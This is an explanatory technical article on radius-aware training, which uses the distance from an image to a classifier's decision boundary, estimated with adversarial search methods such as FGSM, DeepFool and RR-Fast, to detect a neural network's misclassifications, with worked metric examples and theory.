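# Radius-aware training: making a classifier's adversarial margin reveal its errors

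## Detecting a classifier's errors, and what the robust radius is

Radius-aware training is a way of training a classifier so that its mistakes are easier to detect. The classifier is usually a neural network that sorts images into categories, the kind for which Yan and Weng (2025) introduced the method in *RAT*. It is a method for error detection, which means deciding, without the true label, whether a classifier's prediction is likely to be wrong. Papers also call this misclassification detection or failure prediction.

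A classifier with 95% test accuracy is wrong on one input in twenty, but accuracy doesn't identify which one, so it can't replace error detection. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) gives the example of a radiology triage tool, which has to act on its own output or pass the case to a person, image by image. With a good error detector, the person sees mostly the doubtful cases.

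### A score and a threshold

Almost every error-detection method uses a function C to give each input x a confidence score C(x), and researchers disagree about which C to use. The user picks a threshold τ. If C(x) is at least τ, the system accepts the prediction; otherwise it flags a likely error. Raising τ catches more errors but also flags more correct predictions, so the best setting depends on how serious an error would be for the user.

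The usual score for detecting errors is softmax confidence, which is computed from the same outputs as the prediction. The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, called a logit, and the network predicts the class with the largest logit. The softmax function turns the logits $f_1, \dots, f_K$ into probabilities, $p_i = e^{f_i} / \sum_j e^{f_j}$, and softmax confidence is the probability of the predicted class. Papers abbreviate it as MSP or MSR, for maximum softmax probability or response. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed it as the baseline for later work to improve on.

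Softmax confidence is a poor estimate of the probability that a prediction is correct. Hendrycks and Gimpel averaged it over wrong predictions only and got 86% on MNIST (handwritten digits), 80% on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and 66% on CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes). A digit classifier given random noise produced a confidence of 91%. They attribute these high values to the exponential in the softmax, which turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities.

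The wrong predictions still tended to score lower than the right ones, which can be enough for a threshold to separate them. But many correct predictions also score 99%, so a threshold can't remove a wrong prediction at 99% without removing them too. Yan and Weng kept only predictions above some probability, raised the cutoff, and found that every score they tried got worse at telling right from wrong among what remained. They propose the robust radius as a score that degrades less at high confidence.

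Plain softmax confidence is a strong rival. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, compared scores from four research communities that had mostly not tested against each other, and found that softmax confidence performed best overall. Four years later, Kalita and Singh still count it among the scores that are hard to outperform.

### Grading a score on ten predictions

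Suppose a classifier makes ten predictions, a score ranks them from most to least trustworthy, and the errors are at ranks 7 and 10.

| Rank | Prediction | Error rate if the user accepts everything down to this rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | correct | 0 at each rank |
| 7 | wrong | 1/7 ≈ 0.143 |
| 8 | correct | 1/8 = 0.125 |
| 9 | correct | 1/9 ≈ 0.111 |
| 10 | wrong | 2/10 = 0.200 |

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Eight correct and two wrong predictions make 16 pairs. The error at rank 10 scores below all eight correct predictions. The error at rank 7 scores below six of them and above the two at ranks 8 and 9. So 14 pairs are in the right order, and the AUROC is 14/16 = 0.875. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.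 Hendrycks and Gimpel's softmax confidence reached 0.97 on MNIST, 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and 0.87 on CIFAR-100, which are respectable results given how poorly it works as a literal probability of being correct.

FPR95 is the share of correct predictions that the system rejects when the threshold is just high enough to catch 95% of the errors. With only two errors, catching 95% means catching both, so the system has to reject everything from rank 7 down. That includes the correct predictions at ranks 8 and 9, which are two of the eight correct predictions, so FPR95 is 25%.

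AURC (the area under the risk–coverage curve) is the error rate among accepted predictions, averaged over all acceptance levels. Lower is better. For a finite list, *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) calculates it by accepting the top prediction alone, then the top two, and so on through the whole list, and averaging the error rates. Here the average is (0.143 + 0.125 + 0.111 + 0.200)/10 ≈ 0.058. Yan and Weng use AURC as their main measure and multiply it by 1,000, so they would report 58.

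AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving or squaring all ten scores, which are positive, preserves their order, so AUROC stays at 0.875. AURC doesn't change either, but it depends on both the quality of the ranking and the classifier's base error rate, as *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) states. Ranking these ten predictions at random would give an average AURC of 0.2, the error rate. A perfect ranking, with both errors at the bottom, would still give about 0.031.

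Suppose retraining corrects the prediction at rank 10 and changes nothing else. Accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, and AURC improves from 0.058 to 0.048. But AUROC drops from 0.875 to 0.667, because the corrected error was easy to detect and the one that remains scores below only six of the nine correct predictions. Conversely, Jaeger and colleagues warn that a training method that damages accuracy may add easy errors and get a high AUROC as a result. This matters for any method that retrains the classifier, including radius-aware training, because two differently trained networks make different errors, so their AUROCs measure detection of different sets of errors.

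AURC has a defect of its own, which is that it punishes confident errors very heavily. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, work out how much each error contributes by rank. If an error has the r-th lowest score among n predictions, it adds

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{n-1} + \dots + \frac{1}{n-r+1}\right).$$

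In a list of ten, an error at the bottom adds 0.010 to AURC and an error at the top adds 0.293, nearly thirty times as much. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) show a misleading result of this weighting on CIFAR-10. One method had a better AURC than another despite lower accuracy and a worse ranking, because a handful of the other method's 446 errors were very confident. The images in that handful were ambiguous or mislabeled. A small difference in AURC may therefore come from very few images, so it helps to report accuracy and AUROC alongside it.

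### Calibration is not ranking

A classifier is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the predictions it makes with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. To compute it, we group predictions into bins by confidence, then average the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by its size.

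Calibration is different from error detection. Suppose the same ten predictions all had a confidence of exactly 0.8. Eight of the ten are right, so the calibration is perfect. But all ten scores are tied, so using them to pick out the errors is no better than guessing. Conversely, halving every score in a perfect ranking ruins the calibration but doesn't affect detection, because the order stays the same.

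The distinction matters in practice because the standard remedy for overconfidence targets calibration. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) showed that calibration had worsened in modern networks even as accuracy improved, and recommended temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one constant before the softmax. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025), Rabanser and Papernot prove that recalibration which preserves the order of the scores leaves the accepted predictions unchanged at every acceptance level. With more than two classes, temperature scaling can change the order of some predictions, since each probability depends on all the logits. But the effect is small. In Rabanser and Papernot's CIFAR-100 experiments, temperature scaling clearly improved calibration and left the shortfall from a perfect ranking largely unchanged. Other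 calibration methods may do harm, since *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (2023) found that popular ones generally made error detection worse.

### Distance to the boundary

If rescaling the confidence doesn't help, a better detector needs a score that ranks predictions differently. One candidate is the robust radius, a geometric quantity.

Think of an image as a point in a space with one axis per pixel value. A CIFAR image, 32 pixels square with three colours, is a point in 3,072 dimensions. The classifier carves this space into regions, one for each class it can predict, and the decision boundary is the surface where regions meet and the two highest logits tie. The robust radius of an input is its distance to that surface:

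$$r(x) = \min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_\infty \quad \text{such that} \quad \hat{y}(x+\delta) \neq \hat{y}(x).$$

Here $\hat{y}(x)$ is the predicted class, δ is a change to the image, and $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value. A radius of 8/255 means that changes of at most eight steps on the 255-step brightness scale can flip the prediction, but changes that are all smaller cannot. Changing every pixel by eight steps gives the same $\|\delta\|_\infty$ as changing only one pixel by eight steps. Papers also call the radius the input-space margin or adversarial margin.

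The formula for the robust radius does not use the true label, so the radius can serve as a score on new inputs. Wrong predictions have a radius too, and it is large when the input lies deep inside the wrong region.

The logit margin is a different quantity with a confusingly similar name. It is the gap between the highest and second-highest logit,

$$m(x) = f_{\hat{y}}(x) - \max_{j \neq \hat{y}} f_j(x),$$

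and a single pass through the network yields it. Both margins are zero on the boundary, but the logit margin measures output scores and the radius measures pixels. Double all the logits of a network and every logit margin doubles. Softmax confidence goes up as well. No prediction changes anywhere, however, so the boundary stays put and so does every radius.

The radius depends on both the logit margin and how fast the logits change as the image changes. Suppose two images both have a logit margin of 4, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Near the first image, the worst direction of change reduces the margin at a steady rate of 100 per unit, so the radius is 0.04. Near the second, the rate is 400 and the radius is 0.01. In general, we can only bound the radius. If the margin m(x) can shrink at a rate of at most L (the Lipschitz constant), the prediction stays the same for every change of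 size up to m(x)/L. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) cites this guarantee for changes measured by Euclidean length. The same reasoning applies when size means the largest pixel change, if L uses that measure too.

Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, point out that the bound still allows the one of two inputs that is farther from the boundary to have the smaller logit margin. They then compared how distance and logit margin rank inputs in networks trained to resist small input changes. The rankings largely agreed in most of these networks, with correlations as high as 0.86, but not in two CIFAR-10 models. These results count against the radius as much as for it, because measuring the distance takes a lot of computation and adds nothing to a single pass wherever the logit margin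 already ranks inputs the same way.

Computing the exact radius of a deep network is intractable in general, so researchers search for a change to the input that flips the prediction and record its size. The radius can be no larger than that change. If the search fails, they learn nothing about the radius, because a better search might have succeeded.

### Searching for harmful changes, and training on them

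The search methods come from work on adversarial attacks, which are small input changes designed to make a classifier fail. The attack budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient of the loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce, with respect to each pixel. It then moves every pixel by the full budget, in a single step, in the direction that raises the loss: $x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell)$. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each, and brings the image back within the budget whenever a step exceeds it. PGD is slower but usually finds more changes that fool the classifier. Yan and Weng's two radius estimators, RR-BS and RR-Fast, both take their search direction from FGSM. At each step, adversarial training changes the training inputs within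 the budget to raise the loss, then adjusts the network to lower the loss on the changed inputs. This pushes the boundary away from the data. Yan and Weng found that it does so for both right and wrong predictions, which does not necessarily make them easier to tell apart.

Radius-aware training uses adversarial training only on inputs that the network currently classifies correctly. For misclassified inputs, it trains the network on nearby versions that are easier to classify. This is meant to place correct predictions far from the decision boundary and wrong ones close to it, so that a small radius indicates a likely error. It is still unclear whether a radius trained this way detects errors that softmax confidence misses and, if it does, whether the improvement comes from treating wrong predictions separately or from adversarial training alone.

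## Theory: when distance from the boundary indicates correctness

Yan and Weng justify the radius as a confidence score with the intuition that a prediction near the decision boundary deserves less confidence than one far from it. They then check this by measurement. For some simple problems, we can also calculate how often a prediction is right at each distance. The calculation shows what must be true for the same reasoning to work for a neural network.

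### Two overlapping classes

Suppose there are two equally common classes, + and −, whose inputs form two round clouds of the same width. Each cloud is a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ in every direction, and the centres are at μ and −μ. The density of a cloud falls off with the squared distance from its centre, so the log-odds between the classes at an input x are

$$\log \frac{P(+ \mid x)}{P(- \mid x)} = \frac{\|x+\mu\|^2 - \|x-\mu\|^2}{2\sigma^2} = \frac{2\,\mu \cdot x}{\sigma^2}.$$

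The best possible classifier predicts + when this number is positive and − when it is negative. Its boundary is therefore the flat surface μ·x = 0, halfway between the centres, and the Euclidean distance from x to that surface is r = |μ·x|/‖μ‖. Substituting r into the log-odds gives

$$P(\text{correct} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-2\|\mu\| r/\sigma^2)}.$$

So the only input property that affects the probability of being right is the distance. With ‖μ‖ = σ = 1, a prediction is right 55% of the time at distance 0.1, 88% at distance 1, and 98% at distance 2. Measuring distance by the largest pixel change would multiply every r by the same constant, so the ranking wouldn't change.

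Even here, many errors go undetected. The classifier is right 84% of the time, and the AUROC of the radius is about 0.80. No other score can do better, because the radius ranks inputs by the probability that the classifier is right. The undetected errors are inputs from one cloud that fall well inside the other. If the centres are twice as far apart, accuracy rises to 98% and the AUROC to about 0.96.

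The radius works perfectly in this setting, but it is unnecessary. A classifier that has learned the right probabilities has a logit margin of exactly 2‖μ‖r/σ², so its softmax confidence equals P(correct | x). Softmax confidence therefore ranks the inputs in the same order as the radius, and computing it takes a single pass through the network.

Statisticians often replace the Gaussian assumption with weaker ones. *Best-scored Random Forest Classification* (2019) assumes that an input's label becomes close to a coin toss as the input approaches the boundary. Predictions near the boundary are then doubtful, but some distant ones may be too. *Improved Classification Rates under Refined Margin Conditions* (2016) uses a condition in the opposite direction, which limits how noisy a label can be at a given distance from the boundary. Error detection needs both conditions, but they apply to the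 ideal boundary, where the true class probabilities are equal, and a trained network's boundary can differ from it.

If we tilt the boundary but keep it passing through the midpoint, the radius becomes less informative, but a larger radius still means a better chance of being right. With a tilt of angle θ, a prediction at distance r is right with probability 1/(1+exp(−2‖μ‖r cos θ/σ²)). A tilt of 60 degrees lowers this probability from 88% to 73% at a distance of 1. Shifting the boundary sideways is much worse, as an example below shows.

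### The radius of a network

The boundary of a deep network is curved, so we have to approximate the distance to it. The gap between the logit of the predicted class $\hat{y}$ and that of a rival class $j$ is $g_j(x) = f_{\hat{y}}(x) - f_j(x)$. The prediction changes when one of these gaps reaches zero.

Now let every pixel change by at most t. If we change pixel k by t in whichever direction lowers the gap, the gap shrinks by about $t\,|\partial g_j/\partial x_k|$. Doing this to all pixels at once shrinks it by about $t\,\|\nabla_x g_j\|_1$, where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values. So the gap closes at about $t = g_j/\|\nabla_x g_j\|_1$, and the rival whose gap closes first determines the radius:

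$$r(x) \approx \min_{j \neq \hat{y}} \frac{g_j(x)}{\|\nabla_x g_j(x)\|_1}.$$

*Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues, 2018) derives this formula for a family of distance measures. For Euclidean distance, the denominator is the Euclidean length of the gradient. The formula is exact for a linear classifier, so it reproduces the distance in the Gaussian example. Like the true radius, the estimate doesn't change when all the logits double.

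Distances measured inside a network are less stable than distances in pixels. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) points out that in a network with ReLU units, which pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero, someone can multiply the weights of one layer by a positive constant and divide those of the next by the same constant. This changes distances at the rescaled layer but leaves distances in pixels and the network's classifications the same.

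The formula contains only gaps and gradients. For a given rival class, then, the radius can rank two inputs differently from the logit gap only if their gradients differ in size. Take two images, A and B, each with one serious rival class:

| | Logit gap | Gradient size | Softmax confidence | Estimated radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 4 | 4,000 | 98% | 0.001 |
| Image B | 2 | 500 | 88% | 0.004 |

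We should trust A more if we go by softmax confidence, but B more if we go by the radius, since flipping B's prediction takes a change four times as large.

The nearest rival doesn't have to be the runner-up, either. Suppose image B had another rival class with a gap of 3 and a gradient size of 1,500. That gap would close at 0.002, before the runner-up's gap closes at 0.004. The logit margin uses only the two highest logits, so it leaves this rival out.

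Ngnawé and colleagues call a network margin-consistent if the radius and the logit margin rank all inputs in the same order. They prove that a network has this property exactly when, for every cutoff on the radius, some cutoff on the logit margin separates the same inputs. The radius can detect errors better than the logit margin only if gradient sizes vary enough to change the order of the inputs. When the order of two inputs changes, the one with the smaller radius also has to be more likely to be misclassified, and the formula does not guarantee this.

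The formula also assumes that the gradient stays the same all the way from the image to the boundary. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, avoid this assumption with a local form of the Lipschitz bound m(x)/L. Let $L_j$ be the largest gradient size of the gap $g_j$ anywhere within a distance R of the image. Then

$$r(x) \ge \min\left\{ \min_{j \neq \hat{y}} \frac{g_j(x)}{L_j},\; R \right\}.$$

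The result also covers ReLU networks, even though their gradients jump at some points. If the gradient size for image B reached 1,000 somewhere nearby, the guaranteed radius would be 0.002, half the first-order estimate. Finding the largest gradient is hard, so Weng and colleagues estimate it from a random sample of points. This makes the calculation feasible for large networks, but the resulting radius is no longer guaranteed.

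The accuracy of the straight-line approximation depends on how curved the boundary is. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Mickisch, Assion and colleagues, 2020) cites experiments by Fawzi and colleagues in which the boundary near natural images was flat in most directions and curved in only a few. This is encouraging, but the boundary may still be curved in the direction that matters for the radius.

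### When the outputs already hold the information

The radius depends on the size of the gradient, which isn't one of the network's outputs. Kalita and Singh give a condition under which such a quantity still gives no information beyond those outputs.

Their result concerns six mild image operations: a two-degree rotation, 10% increases in brightness and in contrast, faint noise, slight blur, and JPEG compression. They record how far each operation moves the logits, and build scores from how stable the prediction is. If, among images with the same original logits, these movements are unrelated to whether the prediction is correct, then no score that combines the logits and the stability has a higher AUROC than the best score built from the logits alone.

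To see why, take 100 images with identical logits, of which the network gets 90 right and 10 wrong. Suppose some operation flips half of the predictions. If flipping is unrelated to correctness, the flipped half contains 45 correct predictions and 5 errors, and so does the other half. A prediction has a 90% chance of being correct in either half, so knowing whether it flipped doesn't help us detect errors. The same holds for any other set of logits, and for any score we calculate from the movements.

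No ranking of predictions beats ranking them by their probability of being correct. Suppose we accept a prediction with a 60% chance of being correct and reject one with a 90% chance. If we swapped the two, we would expect to accept more correct predictions and fewer errors. Any ranking that departs from the order of the probabilities allows a swap like this, so it can't be better than that order. (This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma.) The movements don't change these probabilities, so they don't change the best achievable AUROC.

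A useful operation, by contrast, might flip 8 of the 10 wrong predictions but only 36 of the 90 correct ones. Then 54 of the 56 stable predictions are correct (96%), compared with 36 of the 44 flipped ones (82%). Ranking stable predictions above flipped ones gives an AUROC of 0.70, whereas any score based on the logits gives 0.5 on these images.

The proof doesn't use the mildness of the operations, or even the fact that they are operations, so it also applies to the robust radius. If the radius is unrelated to correctness among images with the same logits, it can't improve on the best score built from the logits. By the first-order formula, the radius varies among such images only because their gradients do. So the question is whether wrong predictions tend to have steeper gradients than correct predictions with the same outputs.

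The evidence that the condition holds doesn't carry over to the radius. Kalita and Singh found that it nearly holds on clean images, but only for their six operations, which change an image without regard to the network's weak points. The radius depends on the direction in which the network is most sensitive. A prediction could stay the same under blurring and JPEG compression and still have a boundary very close by in that direction. Their measurements are a reason to test the radius against the logits, but they aren't enough to predict the result.

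Another of their theorems applies in full to adversarial changes as well as rotations. If any change to the input flips the prediction, the original logit margin was at most √2 times the Euclidean distance the logits moved. For example, the smallest movement that closes a margin of 4 lowers the top logit by 2 and raises a rival by 2, a distance of √8 ≈ 2.83. But the theorem constrains how far the logits move, not how far the pixels do, so it doesn't determine the radius.

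A radius that beats softmax confidence in an experiment may still not beat the best score built from the logits. Softmax confidence reduces all the logits to one number and may do so badly, so a radius could beat it merely by recovering information that the logits already contained. To show that the radius contributes something new, an experimenter has to compare it with a score fitted to all the logits.

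The condition also describes one fixed network, whereas training changes the logits as well as the radii. Radius-aware training may give doubtful inputs less confident outputs as well as smaller radii. If it does, softmax confidence will also become a better indicator of correctness, and the radius may still add little to it.

Kalita and Singh expect the condition to fail when something such as heavy noise or an adversarial attack has corrupted the outputs. If an attacker flips the prediction by changing each pixel by at most ε, undoing the change flips it back. The attacked image therefore has a radius of at most ε, however confident the network is about it.

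Whether that exposes the attack depends on the radii of untouched images. With ε = 2/255, or about 0.008, an untouched image stands out only if its radius is larger than ε. Yan and Weng measured a median radius of 0.0009 for correct predictions in one ordinarily trained network, and the guarantee is useless in a network like that.

### Why stretching every radius is not enough

Adversarial training makes radii larger, but larger radii alone don't improve AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose three correct predictions have radii of 2, 4 and 8, and two wrong ones have radii of 1 and 3. Of the six pairs of a correct and a wrong prediction, five are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6 ≈ 0.83. Multiplying all five radii by the same positive factor preserves their order and leaves the AUROC at 0.83. Doubling only the correct predictions' radii gives 4, 8 and 16 against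 1 and 3, which raises the AUROC to 1. To improve AUROC, training therefore has to change the order of some correct and wrong predictions.

Yan and Weng tested this reasoning on a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, with an attack budget of 0.001. They trained it normally, with adversarial training, and with reverse adversarial training, which changes the training inputs to lower the loss.

| Training | Median radius, correct | Median radius, wrong | Ratio | AUROC |
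|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.00089 | 0.00017 | 5.3 | 0.829 |
| Adversarial | 0.00334 | 0.00049 | 6.8 | 0.825 |
| Reverse adversarial | 0.00025 | 0.00005 | 5.5 | 0.825 |

Adversarial training enlarged both medians, reverse adversarial training reduced both, and neither improved AUROC. Yan and Weng attribute this to each method treating correct and wrong predictions alike, which is why radius-aware training combines the two methods.

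The explanation fits the table only roughly. Adversarial training multiplied the median for correct predictions by 3.7 and the median for wrong ones by 2.9, which moved the medians further apart, yet AUROC fell slightly. This can happen because AUROC depends on how much the two groups overlap, which their medians don't determine.

The argument also has a gap. It shows that a uniform stretch, or any other change that keeps the radii in order, can't raise AUROC, but adversarial training needn't change the radii in either way. A training objective can treat all inputs alike and still enlarge some radii much more than others. In a later experiment by Yan and Weng on a different network, adversarial training alone did raise AUROC. So the scaling argument proves that the radii of correct and wrong predictions have to change differently, but not that the training objective has to treat those predictions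 differently.

### Where distance should mislead

Some errors lie deep inside the wrong region, and the Gaussian example shows how this can happen. If ‖μ‖ = σ = 1 as before, but only 2% of the training examples belong to class +, the best classifier predicts + only on strong evidence. Its boundary moves 1.95 units from the midpoint towards the + side, past the centre of the + cloud.

When this classifier is tested on equal numbers of both classes, it correctly labels only 17% of the + inputs. The centre of the + cloud is 0.95 units inside the − region, and a prediction of − at that point is right 12% of the time. A prediction of + only 0.1 units from the boundary is right 98% of the time. Any threshold on the radius that accepts this + prediction also accepts the − prediction. Softmax confidence fails in the same way because, in this classifier, it depends only on distance from the boundary.

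Kalita and Singh produced errors of this kind in a real classifier by removing 98% of the training images of two classes. The predictions for those classes stayed stable under their operations even though most were now wrong. As a remedy, they tested correcting each logit for the difference between its class's share of the training data and its share of the test data. In the Gaussian example, this moves the boundary back exactly to the midpoint. But the correction only moves the boundary, and a user who looked only at radii would have no sign that anything was wrong.

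Mislabelled test images have a similar effect. If a photograph of a cat is labelled as a dog, a good classifier will place it well inside the cat region, and the evaluation will count this as a confident error. No score computed from the image could flag it, nor should it, because the classifier's prediction is correct.

Some correct predictions also lie close to the boundary. In the balanced Gaussian example, about 5% of inputs are within 0.1 of the boundary, and 52% of the predictions there are right, so rejecting these inputs discards slightly more correct predictions than errors. Training can't fix this, because the radius depends only on the image, and the correct and wrong predictions here have the same kinds of images. The swapping argument applies to the image as well as to the logits, so for a given classifier, no score computed from the image can beat the probability of being correct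 given that image.

A prediction can also be close to the boundary and still be almost certainly right. For example, a second pair of classes might differ only in fine detail, so that their clouds are narrow and close together, with ‖μ‖ = 0.25 and σ = 0.1. A prediction between these two classes at a distance of 0.1 from the boundary is right 99% of the time, while a prediction for the original pair at a distance of 1 is right only 88% of the time. Ranking by radius puts the 88% prediction above the 99% one. Ranking by softmax confidence gives the correct order if the network has learned the right probabilities.

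The radius is misleading here because it divides by the gradient size. The log-odds grow by 50 per unit of distance for the narrow pair, compared with 2 for the wide pair. That steepness is real evidence about the class, and dividing by it discards the evidence. A steep gradient can therefore mean either that a prediction is fragile or that the network is drawing a fine distinction correctly. Image A, with a gap of 4 and a radius of 0.001, could be an example of either.

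Only measurement can show which is more common in image classifiers. Mickisch and colleagues found that, as the intuition predicts, wrongly classified images lie closer to the boundary on average than correctly classified ones, under both standard and adversarial training. But wrong predictions also have lower softmax confidence on average, so the finding does not show whether the radius can help detect any errors that softmax confidence would miss.

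## Measuring the radius in trained networks

In the Gaussian example, a formula gave the distance to the boundary. For a trained network, researchers have to search for the boundary, and different searches give different radii. The choice of search affects both how much computation it takes to use the radius as a score and how well the score detects errors.

### Why the exact radius is out of reach

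If we fix which of a network's ReLU units are on (passing their input through) and which are off, the network becomes a linear function of the pixels, and the nearest point where two logits tie is easy to find. But changing the image can switch units on or off. A network with 300 units has up to $2^{300}$ on/off patterns, about $10^{90}$, and the nearest tie could be in any of them.

Exact solvers rule out most patterns without examining them one by one, but they can still be slow. Checking whether any change within a given budget flips a prediction is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it quickly for every network. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) cites a solver that can take a few hours on a single example for a network with five inputs, five outputs and 300 hidden units, while a CIFAR classifier has 3,072 inputs.

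Approximating the radius with a guarantee is also hard. Weng and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always come within a factor of about ln n of the true value, where n is the number of units. For 10,000 units that factor is about 9. They measure the size of a change by summing all the pixel changes, so their proof doesn't directly cover a radius measured by the largest pixel change.

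Their own algorithms instead compute a guaranteed lower bound on the radius. On small networks, the bounds came within a factor of two or three of the exact values. Researchers still face the same choice. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes verifiers as either approximating the answer or using more computation to get a complete one.

Error detection doesn't need a guarantee, however, because AUROC depends only on the order of the radii. An overestimate does harm only if it changes that order.

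### DeepFool and FAB

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) estimates the radius iteratively. It replaces the network with a linear approximation around the image, finds the nearest point where a rival class would tie, and moves the image there. The real network usually doesn't tie at that point, so DeepFool repeats the process from there until the prediction changes. The total displacement is the estimate of the radius. The first-order formula from the theory section gives the first move, and the later moves correct for curvature.

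*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) calls DeepFool very effective in practice but notes that it may not find the smallest change. Each step takes the shortest route from where the previous one ended, but the steps together may not form the shortest route from the original image.

Croce and Hein (2019) introduced FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary) in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*. It also uses gradients to estimate where the boundary is, but *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) explains that FAB stays close to the boundary while reducing the size of the change to the input.

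This takes many passes through the network. *AttackBench* (2024), a comparison of attack software, recorded 311 forward and 1,544 backward passes for FAB on one network, with size again measured as the sum of the pixel changes. The original code flipped 94% of the predictions there, while another library's version of FAB flipped 5% with the same number of passes. A measured radius can therefore depend on the software as well as the method.

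### RR-BS: a binary search along one line

Yan and Weng wanted to estimate the radius quickly enough to do so for every prediction. Their two estimators, RR-BS and RR-Fast, save time by searching in only one direction, d. As in FGSM, d is the sign of the loss gradient, but the loss is computed with the predicted class in place of the true label. The image x + td differs from x by t at every pixel, so if the network classifies it differently from x, the radius is at most t.

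The direction is a compromise between rival classes. The usual classification loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the predicted class's probability, and differentiating it gives

$$\nabla_x \ell = \sum_{j \neq \hat{y}} p_j \, \nabla_x (f_j - f_{\hat{y}}).$$

The direction weights each rival class in proportion to its probability. For a linear network with two classes, this direction is the best one. With more classes, it gives the most weight to the most probable rival, which may not be the nearest.

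The formula also shows how the estimate depends on the softmax temperature T, the one setting that users have to choose. Changing T doesn't move the boundary, so T affects the estimate only through the weights $p_j$. This fits Yan and Weng's finding that their estimators are less sensitive to T than ODIN and DOCTOR, two confidence scores computed from the network's outputs. Yan and Weng still used a fifth of the test images to choose T from fifteen values.

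RR-BS finds t in two stages. Take an image whose prediction changes at t = 0.00167 along the chosen direction, and suppose the search starts at 0.0005:

1. Double the budget until the prediction changes. It stays the same at 0.0005 and 0.001, and changes at 0.002, so the crossing is between 0.001 and 0.002.
2. Test the midpoint and keep the half that contains the crossing. The prediction is unchanged at 0.0015, so the crossing is above it. It is different at 0.00175, so the crossing is below that. Repeat until the passes run out.

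The whole procedure takes one backward pass and 25 forward passes. Here, one forward pass is for the original image, three are for the doubling stage, and the remaining 21 are for the halving stage. The 21 halvings locate the crossing to within a billionth, which is far more precise than necessary.

The important errors arise when a different direction would reach the boundary sooner, or when the line leaves the predicted region, returns to it and leaves again, in which case the search may find a later crossing. To improve the direction, Yan and Weng also tested a slower version that replaces FGSM with PGD at each budget.

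### RR-Fast: two points and a straight line

RR-Fast keeps the single direction but replaces the binary search with a calculation. It evaluates the network at the image and at a point 0.01 along the direction d, and assumes that every logit changes linearly between them.

Suppose that a network with three classes has these outputs for the image from the RR-BS example:

| Class | Output at the image | Output at t = 0.01 | Slope | Overtakes the predicted class at |
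|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 5 | −3 | −800 | |
| Rival A | 3 | 7 | 400 | 2/1,200 ≈ 0.00167 |
| Rival B | 1 | 13 | 1,200 | 4/2,000 = 0.002 |

The slope is the change in output divided by 0.01. Rival A starts 2 behind and gains 400 + 800 = 1,200 per unit, so it draws level at 0.00167. Rival B starts 4 behind and gains 2,000 per unit, so it takes until 0.002. The smaller number is the estimate, 0.00167. In general, if $h_i(t)$ is the output for class i at distance t along the line, rival i draws level at

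$$t_i = \frac{h_{\hat{y}}(0) - h_i(0)}{h_i'(0) - h_{\hat{y}}'(0)}.$$

When the denominator is zero or negative, the gap to the rival class isn't shrinking, so $t_i$ is infinite. The calculation takes one backward and two forward passes.

Yan and Weng print this formula with the two slopes in the opposite order. Their version would give −0.00167 and −0.002 here, and their rule replaces negative values with infinity, so this image would have no finite radius. The printed order is probably a misprint, because the correct order follows from their preceding equations.

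A step of 0.01 is also large for this purpose, about eleven times the median radius of correct predictions in the ordinarily trained ResNet-18 from the theory section and three times the median after adversarial training. For most images in such networks, the second point probably lies well past the boundary. In that case, the measured slope is an average across the boundary rather than the slope at the image.

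Curvature can bias the estimate. Suppose rival A gained on the predicted class at 2,400 per unit near the image and more slowly farther out, with the outputs at 0.01 unchanged. The true crossing would be at 0.00083, but RR-Fast would still return 0.00167. Such errors damage the ranking only if some images have much more curvature than others.

### How much precision matters

Yan and Weng found that error detection is less sensitive to the accuracy of the radius estimate, and argued that speed may matter more to users. Their evidence is a comparison on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28, a wide convolutional network. The softmax and RR-BS results are identical to those they report elsewhere for the network trained with RAT, so this is apparently the same network.

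| Score | AUROC | AURC × 1,000 | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.9373 | 2.36 | 952 |
| RR-Fast | 0.9574 | 1.53 | 825 |
| RR-BS | 0.9585 | 1.60 | 60 |
| FAB | 0.9634 | 1.27 | 18 |
| RR-BS with PGD | 0.9649 | 1.14 | 9 |
| DeepFool | 0.9583 | 1.42 | 6 |

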